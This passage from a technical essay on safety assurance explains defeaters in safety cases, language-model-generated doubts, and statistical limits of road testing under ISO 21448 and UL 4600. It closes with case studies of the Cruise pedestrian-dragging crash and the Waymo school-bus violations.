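Claims that rest directly on evidence need more judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false, for example with the measure log [P(*E*|*C*) / P(*E*|not *C*)]. The claim is treated as true if the result is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero and false if it is strongly negative. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying are weak evidence by this measure. A fleet with a once-in-30-years hazard has a 37% chance of the same clean record, so the record is only about 2.7 times as likely without the hazard. Passing a test that a faulty bubble detector would pass once in 1,000 attempts gives a ratio of about 1,000.

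Suppose a hospital reports that a patient received the drug meant for the next bed, which is the pump's fifth hazard. At the start, C1 to C4 are true. The side claim K is also true, because its author supported it with claims about the team and its procedures, and so the top claim S is true. An assessor then attaches a defeater to K, stating that the pump has a hazard outside the log. Nobody has investigated the defeater yet, so it is unsupported. This makes K and S unsupported too, although C1 to C4 are still true.

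The manufacturer investigates. If it finds that the patient received the right drug and the mistake was in the hospital's paperwork, the defeater is false, and K and S become true again. The author keeps the defeater and its answer in the case as commentary, so the next person with the same worry can find them.

If the pump's records confirm the mix-up, the defeater is true, or "sustained" in Bloomfield and colleagues' terminology. K stays unsupported, or becomes false if the author has marked the defeater as exact. S is unsupported in either case. The manufacturer now has to address the flaw. It might add a barcode check to the pump that matches each prescription to the patient, record the hazard in the log, and add a subclaim C5 to the argument, supported by tests of the check. The rules also allow the manufacturer to accept a flaw as a residual risk if it is insignificant, but giving a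 patient the wrong drug would almost certainly not qualify.

After these changes K refers to five hazards, the defeater no longer applies, and S can be true again. This seems a little too easy, because the new K rests on the same claims about the team and its procedures, and those procedures did not stop the team from missing the mix-up. A careful assessor would add the doubt that a process that missed one hazard may have missed others. No test report can remove this doubt completely. S is unsupported while the doubt stays open, so to close the case somebody has to judge the doubt not credible or accept it as a residual risk.

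Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that no hazard analysis can be perfect, and they allow for a second assessment in which an assessor adds up percentages of doubt. With 1% doubt about each of C1 to C4 and 10% about K, the doubt about S is 14%, most of it from K. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show where more work would help. The rules don't help the assessor find the doubts, a task that Bloomfield and colleagues compare to hazard analysis and leave for a separate document.

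GSN has a similar feature called the dialectic extension. An author can challenge a box or the line between two boxes, and a large X marks whatever the challenge has refuted. The extension has no "unsupported" value, and the GSN standard leaves it to expert judgement how far a refutation affects the rest of the argument and whether to keep old challenges in the finished diagram. An author could therefore cross out K without the notation requiring a change to S.

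An old doubt is useful to a later reader only if the record explains why the team dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that teams document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. It proposes a standard card with 16 criteria, including who contributed to the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, the reasons for dismissing it and the residual risk. The card should also name events that would reopen the question. Suppose the pump's makers had once dismissed the risk of a wrong prescription because nurses typed every prescription at the bedside. The card could have listed "any new way of entering prescriptions" as a trigger, and the software update would then have reopened the question. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but not yet with users. Another limitation is that a card's author has to think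 of the trigger in advance.

### Turning doubts into measurements

The CERN case also produced indicators that engineers can monitor while the accelerator runs. In *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*, Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) looked for claims and defeaters about measurable things, especially in residual risks and undeveloped parts of the argument. They found 19 indicators. Twelve are "lagging" indicators, which count past failures or breaches of safety barriers, and seven are "leading" indicators, which count events that tend to come before a failure. Rees and colleagues call them key performance indicators, but those with a threshold work like the safety performance indicators (SPIs) used in other industries.

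Claim C0140, for example, is that the system will identify detector failures and report them to the control room. The indicator is fewer than one unreported critical failure per run, although someone can count such a failure only after discovering it another way. For the dumping system, the threshold is at most one asynchronous dump in 365 days.

A count of asynchronous dumps can reveal a problem that a list of their causes would miss. If there were three in a year, the engineers would know that something was wrong even if the safety case did not mention the cause. This works only for causes whose effects the engineers already measure.

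CERN's experts found the indicators reasonable and said that their post-mortem system, which analyses data after a failure, already covered most of them. The exercise added few new measurements but connected existing ones to particular claims. As a stricter safeguard, the post-mortem system also lets operators restart the accelerator only after they have restored its backups and fully normal conditions. This protects against some unlisted faults, because people can notice abnormal conditions without having predicted the fault. This safeguard requires a clear definition of "normal", which CERN has for its accelerator.

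### Doubts proposed by language models

Engineers can overlook doubts through habit or confirmation bias, so several groups have tested whether language models can suggest more. Viger (2025) described one such test in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to a software certification group. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 171 defeaters for parts of two assurance cases, the CERN case and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Each defeater had to state what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. Three reviewers judged about 52% of the defeaters to be specific in all three respects, and only about 5% to be too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

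Eight practitioners also used the model while working on assurance cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in this part of the study came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners. These figures have the same limitation as the recall figure for CERN, since they leave out any doubt that both the model and the practitioners missed.

Viger argues that this is a fairly safe use of language models, because engineers only waste time checking an invented doubt, whereas invented evidence may lead them to trust an unsafe system. That is right for any single doubt, but a long list could still do harm if the engineers took it to mean the search was finished and stopped thinking for themselves.

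Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA are much more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they reviewed 14 works, six of them about generating defeaters, and concluded that none had demonstrated that the idea works. A common test was whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One group gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the LHC and reported that it completely identified more than half of the defeaters. But the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so the models may only have been repeating text they were trained on.

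Graydon and Lehman also ask what defeaters add to ordinary safety analysis. Many published examples are plain failures, such as a loss of power. An FMEA would normally also find defeater D0031 in the CERN case, damage to the permit loop. They suggest comparing the models with a simpler alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for people to use. That would be a fair test of whether the models do more than remind people to look for defeaters.

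It is also difficult to say which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the scores that two reviewers had given to the defeaters for CERN and the cruise control, on a scale from 0 to 2. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

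Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers agreed 56% of the time in their marks on why the cruise control defeaters mattered. Both gave high marks so often that they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance, so kappa was about −0.02. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.33 for the CERN defeaters, and the highest value overall was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, mostly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike, and tested it on those they had scored differently. They report an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of 0.84. But the program apparently gets credit for matching either reviewer, so when one gives a 1 and the other a 2, both answers count as right. The version that Rohlinger and colleagues judged best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately.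 It gave top marks for the explanation to 46 of the 50 CERN defeaters in the test. Its agreement with either reviewer on what the flaw was and why it mattered was close to chance for these defeaters, so engineers cannot yet use a program like this to decide which doubts to ignore.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are far more capable, so these results probably understate what a current model could find. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) described the model-based methods of the time as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that no earlier work had used language models to automate the review of a whole assurance case. A more informative experiment would give a current model the safety case of a system that later had an accident, with both the case and the accident absent from its training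 data, and check whether the model raised the relevant doubt. None of the tests described here did this.

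## Automated driving standards and the estimation of hazards not yet seen

Unlike CERN's accelerator, a well-documented machine in a closed tunnel, a self-driving car has to cope with situations such as ice sliding off lorries, children in fancy dress and roadworks that are on no map. No team could list them all, and two standards for automated driving take this into account. Under ISO 21448, developers argue that the scenarios they have not thought of carry little risk. Under UL 4600, they also keep checking after release whether the argument still holds.

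For the infusion pump, the completeness claim K was that no hazard that matters lies outside the log. The car maker makes the weaker, more realistic claim that hazards outside the log cause harm at less than a stated rate. Engineers can try to measure that rate, so statistics can support a claim that otherwise rests on the staff's skill and the quality of their procedures.

### Harm without a fault

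The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for systems that may be unsafe even when everything works as intended, especially those that rely on complex sensors or machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, on the assumption that the car would otherwise be safe.

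One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway, even though no part has failed. The system's weakness is poor recognition, and the circumstances that expose it are called the triggering condition. The specification can also be the weakness, as when a car cannot handle an unusual road sign because nobody included it in the requirements. An FMEA would probably miss both problems because it starts from parts that break.

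*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" both depend on that term. This matters in Germany, where regulations accept compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### The four areas

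Developers sort the scenarios a car could meet into four areas.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: evaluate the risk and modify the system until it is acceptable | Area 1: no further reduction needed |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: show through testing that the risk is low enough | Area 4: harmless, but nobody has examined it |

A test drive might reveal that low sun behind a cyclist confuses the camera. That scenario then moves from area 3 to area 2, and to area 1 if engineers fix the problem. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A small area 3 could therefore contain most of the risk.

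For area 3, the developer must show with "sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per million kilometres. The developer also chooses a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. Suitable methods include long road tests with a fleet and randomly varying the details of a scenario. Before release, the developer must also plan how to monitor the cars in use.

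Test drives are good evidence only if they resemble ordinary driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that the necessary data must come from customers' cars. If they are right, much of the best evidence about area 3 will become available only after the cars are on sale.

### From an acceptable rate to a test distance

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's example of unnecessary emergency braking. The criterion is that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose people cause one such collision every 2 million kilometres. The developer needs to know how far the test cars must drive without once braking unnecessarily.

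If events occur independently and at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−λ*n*). The developer chooses *n* so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

With λ at one in 2 million, the test distance is 6 million kilometres. The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n* after *n* kilometres, or other independent trials, with no event. The 95% means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

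If a test car brakes without cause even once, it fails. The developer may need to modify the system and start a new test, but cannot extend the failed one, because extra chances after a failure would let through too many bad cars. A test that allowed one event from the outset would have to cover about 4.74/λ, or 9.5 million kilometres. Many good cars would also fail the zero-event test. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance.

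Developers can shorten the test because most unnecessary braking hurts nobody. If another car is close behind one time in ten, and its driver fails to avoid a collision half the time, one in 20 instances of unnecessary braking causes a crash. The permitted rate of unnecessary braking is then 20 times higher, and the test shrinks to 300,000 kilometres.

Putze and colleagues object that such probabilities depend on the system under test. A car that prefers motorways meets more lorries, for example. The standard's calculation also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. A sheet of ice from a lorry might hit a car because the car was following too closely or swerved badly. Putze and colleagues would add up the risk over every known combination of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event. This is an improvement, but it requires them to assume that the harm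 never occurs in any other way. That is the same completeness claim as before, so their sum covers area 2 but not area 3.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy allow a purely qualitative evaluation, so a company may not have to do these calculations.

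### Why driving alone is not enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

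Any death would make the task longer. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe harm is easier to measure because it is more common: at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. (Waymo's robotaxis have since covered distances on this scale, but with paying passengers and changing software.)

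Betschinske and colleagues describe how a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, deals with the problem. The draft suggests that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. Companies can afford that much testing, but the amount isn't derived from the risk.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had found a similar limit for flight software in the early 1990s. Aviation's usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one computer and 34 years for 10,000 computers running in parallel.

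Butler and Finelli also considered a possible way round the limit, in which, say, three teams write separate versions of a program and all three must fail before anyone is hurt. The versions' failure probabilities can be multiplied to give a very small number only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save. The software may well be reliable enough, but nobody can establish that by testing alone.

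### What an update does to the count

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that neither the system nor its environment changes. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, called the RAND analysis dated, partly for this reason, in the mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025). He pointed out that earlier experience could be invalidated by any change in the environment or by any software update, which might come weekly.

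Another participant, Derek Jones, complained that the assumptions were simplistic. Lorenzo Strigini replied that the conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is how far the cars have driven without an accident. Ladkin thought the question and the answer were both still current. The objections make the problem worse, because 275 million miles is not enough if the assumptions fail.

On a strict view, each update resets the count of miles driven to zero. The RAND fleet of 100 cars would drive 420,000 miles a week. If the company released a new version every week, then even with no deaths it could show only that the current version's death rate was below 3/420,000 per mile, or 714 deaths per 100 million miles, about 650 times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles within the week, the company would need about 65,000 cars.

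This is too strict for a change to the colour of a map display. But a company that wants to keep counting the miles driven before an update has to argue that the update made nothing more dangerous, and those miles can't show that. Even small doubts about each update add up. If each weekly update independently has a 1% chance of making the car more dangerous, the chance that none of a year's updates does so is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

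The environment changes even when the software does not. Burton (2022) writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully know how often each situation occurs in real traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. For example, a million miles of driving on dry suburban roads provides little evidence of how a system will perform in snow.

### Combining miles with other evidence

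Companies have evidence about their cars from design reviews, simulations and component tests, as well as from the distance driven. Bayesian statistics can combine all of this evidence, but the assessor must normally first say how likely each possible accident rate is, and few people could defend such a detailed opinion.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped to develop, asks for much less. The assessor states one limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief. Call the human rate *p* and the strength of the belief θ. In the worst case, the good possibility is a rate of exactly *p*/10 and the bad one is a rate just above *p*, where a dangerous car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death,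 the probability that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

θe^(−*np*/10) / [θe^(−*np*/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−*np*)]

Setting this to 95% gives the distance required.

| Initial belief that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

An assessor who starts 90% sure needs little more than a quarter of the RAND distance, while one who starts 50% sure needs slightly more than the full distance. The 95% here is a probability about the car itself, so it is not quite the same as RAND's 95%. Ladkin expected a Bayesian calculation to give similar results, and he is right when there is no strong prior evidence.

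The method is only a partial answer because the assessor must base the 90% on the rest of the safety case, including the hazard analysis whose completeness is in doubt. If the assessor did not allow for unlisted hazards, the formula will not correct the mistake. But the assessor does state the belief openly, so others can dispute it.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 events in which a safety driver had to take over by cause. If 40 causes appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will have a new cause is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

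Let *pᵢ* be the chance that an event has cause *i*. The probability that this cause is absent from *N* events and then appears in the next one is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*. Adding this up over all causes gives the expected chance that the next event has a new cause. The expected number of causes seen exactly once in *N* events is the sum of *Npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1). Dividing that by *N* gives almost the same sum, so the company can estimate the chance of a new cause from the number of causes it has seen exactly once, divided by *N*.

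*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues that unknown unknowns can't be reliably measured, partly because measuring a probability requires knowing the range of possible outcomes. The Good-Turing method is an exception because it estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes without identifying them. For example, if takeovers happen once every 1,000 miles and the method estimates that 1 in 250 will have a new cause, a new cause should appear about every 250,000 miles.

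Like the mileage calculations, the estimate assumes that events are independent and that the system and its environment do not change. An update could introduce causes that had no chance of appearing among the first 10,000 events. The estimate also depends on how analysts categorize the events. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case. An analyst who files this under "pedestrian" will have fewer causes seen once, and so a lower estimate from the same drives, than an analyst who gives it a separate category.

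The Good-Turing estimate also doesn't measure severity. The next new cause could be a plastic bag that makes the car stop unnecessarily, or a child it fails to detect. If events with new causes were on average 100 times as harmful as the others, that 0.4% of events would account for about 29% of the harm.

### Why rare hazards slow learning

Two cars could each have one dangerous event every 100,000 miles, the first from ten hazards that each appear once in a million miles, and the second from 10,000 hazards that each appear once in a billion miles. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when many rare types together make up a large share of the total, and the second car is an extreme example.

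After 10 million miles, each car has had about 100 dangerous events. The first car's engineers have almost certainly seen all ten hazards, and fixing them would remove nearly all the danger. The second car's engineers have seen about 100 of 10,000 hazards, so fixing all the ones they have seen would remove only 1% of the danger. They would need nearly 700 million miles to find and fix half the hazards, even if no fix introduced a new one.

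Engineers can at least use the Good-Turing estimate to help tell which situation they are in. Almost none of the first car's hazards will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next event will be a new hazard is close to zero. For the second car, about 99 of the 100 events will be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%.

This is a serious problem for any plan to shrink area 3 one scenario at a time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable. The paper instead recommends basing the decision to release a car on careful engineering, practicable testing, a strong safety culture and a commitment to monitor the car afterwards. This is realistic, but it exposes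 the public to the remaining hazards while the company is still finding them.

### UL 4600 and the live safety case

UL 4600 makes that commitment part of the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards and testing organisation, published it on 1 April 2020, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The 281-page standard concerns the quality of the safety argument, so it does not prescribe a particular technology or a test that every car must pass. It covers machine learning, and companies can use it with ISO 21448, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains. Many of its provisions are prompts to check whether the author has considered a particular problem.

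*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes a "live" safety case built to meet UL 4600. The case links its claims to current test results and fleet data, and any change to the system triggers a check of the claims it might affect. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which advises makers of autonomous vehicles, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Still, they acknowledge that on the day of release there is too little data to be very confident that the car meets its safety targets.

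Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are meant to reveal when a claim has become false. An SPI combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim, under the definition that Koopman and Kane (2021) propose in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. The smoothness of a car's cornering is not an SPI if no safety claim depends on it. As in the CERN case, indicators can be lagging, such as a count of crashes, or leading, such as a count of pedestrians that one camera failed to detect. (Researchers have since proposed similar indicators for AI models.)

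Koopman (2021) supports the claim "the car avoids pedestrians" with three subclaims: the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it cannot steer around them. A company might allow one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, a budget of the size that Koopman and Kane use as an example. One collision after 20 million kilometres would not necessarily mean the claim was false, because a car exactly on budget has an 18% chance of at least one collision by that distance. Koopman and Kane therefore judge this kind of indicator across the whole fleet.

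The company might set the threshold at four collisions in 100 million kilometres. A car with exactly the permitted collision rate would reach it only about 2% of the time, so there would be few false alarms. But a car with three times the permitted rate would stay below the threshold about 65% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more of these cars, but it would also take more acceptable cars off the road. Leading indicators such as missed detections give quicker warnings because they are far more common than collisions, but the company then has to show that they predict collisions.

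If the fourth collision happens, the claim that the car avoids pedestrians is false, even though every test report supporting it may still be valid. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim that the car is safe then becomes unsupported. Wagner and Carlan say the response may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and update the car or the argument. The engineers might find that the car detects people stepping out from behind parked vans too late to stop, a failure the three subclaims did not cover because none of them mentioned time.

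The number of pedestrian collisions, like CERN's count of asynchronous dumps, can expose a hazard that nobody had listed. But it would stay at zero if a car repeatedly forced cyclists off the road without touching anyone.

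## Robotaxi hazards found on the road at Cruise and Waymo

In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street during a manoeuvre that its engineers had designed for safety. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so a count of collisions would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles. Both companies were already operating on public roads with nobody at the wheel when these hazards appeared.

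### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by technical investigators. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

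| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan cross, but it does not consider that the two might collide. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
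| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The collision detector registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it down. |
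| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The car accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the car had reached 18 mph when she came back. The technical investigators found that even at that speed, the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane.

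The car's worst decision was to pull over after it had stopped. A pullover is meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car standing in a traffic lane is a danger to others, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Pulling over is reasonable after another vehicle hits the car's side, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already moving when remote staff connected.

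The car stopped when it did because the woman's body resisted its movement. A front wheel spun, the software detected that the car was not moving as it should, and the degraded mode stopped it. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that someone was trapped, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A general safeguard against abnormal motion limited the harm from a hazard it was not built for, much as CERN's rule about restoring normal conditions can catch faults that nobody listed.

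### What the design should have covered

The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of harm that ISO 21448 addresses.

Koopman thinks the car should have been designed to treat a pedestrian stranded and then struck in the next lane as a warning, and to keep track of a person hit a few feet away. He also thinks that a car should slow down for someone in a crosswalk, as California law requires, rather than rely on a confident prediction to keep that person safe, and that after any collision it should wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has established where every pedestrian is, including whether anyone is underneath. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

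Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and some inside the company used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They had a point, since few analysts would list a hit-and-run driver throwing a pedestrian from one lane into another. But the dragging did not depend on that sequence. A pedestrian can end up under a car after almost any collision, and pulling over is then dangerous because the car can drag them.

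An analyst using STPA would have asked when the command "pull over" could cause harm. One plausible answer is "when someone is under the car". The resulting rule, that the car must not pull over while someone is under it, covers many accidents nobody has imagined because it applies however the person got there. The rule still depends on the sensors. Cruise's lidar (which measures distance with laser light) could not detect objects close to the bodywork, so a car that checked for people and found none might have moved anyway. Waiting for a human to look would have been safer.

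### What Cruise told its regulators

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona learned of the dragging almost at once. Within five seconds of the impact they had video and sound, and they could hear the bumps as the car pulled over. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise labelled it a minor collision. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, the crisis team in San Francisco received its first unambiguous message that the car had driven forward with the woman under it.

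More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met its regulators later that day. San Francisco officials saw the full video and discussed it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, maintains that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging and that it found out from another agency. Cruise's lawyers attributed this partly to a poor internet connection when the video was played. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Journalists saw a video that ended at impact.

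A safety case that relies on operating data needs the data to reach someone who will act on it. Here the data was held up first between the contractors and the crisis team, and then between Cruise and the regulators, so the rest of the fleet kept driving with the same pullover software. The chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and pointing to Cruise's overall safety record. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 2 November, when it also recalled 950 cars. Eleven employees involved in briefing officials left, including the chief executive, and Cruise then cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

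Koopman thinks the concealment did Cruise more damage than the crash, and he is probably right about the company's fate. For the public, the more serious failure may have been that Cruise did not take its cars off the road that night, which it could have done without disclosing anything.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, a driver who comes upon a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm generally has to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's engineers knew this, and their cars usually stopped, but some started moving again too soon.

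Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the road. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with this release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

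An update gave an old hazard a new cause, as with the LifeShield pump software. Waymo had left the rule about stopping and the feature for keeping out of the way unchanged, but it had changed a third component, which altered how often the two conflicted. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July, but on earlier software, so those miles offered no protection.

The first event Waymo has traced to this behaviour was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report about the Atlanta case. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

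Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The process took 56 days from the first known event to the last car's update, and there were 12 traffic citations in that time. This was still a quick response by the standards of the car industry, and more so compared with the Nimrod.

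The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 violations. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, and on 24 November an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reported the district's complaint that five violations had come after Waymo assured it on 5 November that a fix was under way. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, since the rollout took another 12 days.

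On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, formally notifying NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo had already updated every car, so it took none of them out of service.

### The remote agent's answer

Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then opened its own investigation. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a company to make them.

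NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the same violation with a different cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three cars driven by people passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

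The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, since the NTSB has not determined a cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but the car had been right to stop, and the system's design let one wrong answer from another state override that correct decision. Waiting another minute would have had almost no downside. The published account omits what the agent could see and why the car requested help.

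In a fault tree, "car passes a stopped school bus" sits above an OR gate, meaning that any one of several causes can produce it. The November update dealt with one cause, and a mistaken remote agent is another. The January incident therefore doesn't prove that the update failed, because the update may have worked perfectly against the cause it was written for. The incident disproved the unstated claim that Waymo had found all the causes. This is the same completeness claim made about the list of hazards, applied here to the causes of one hazard.

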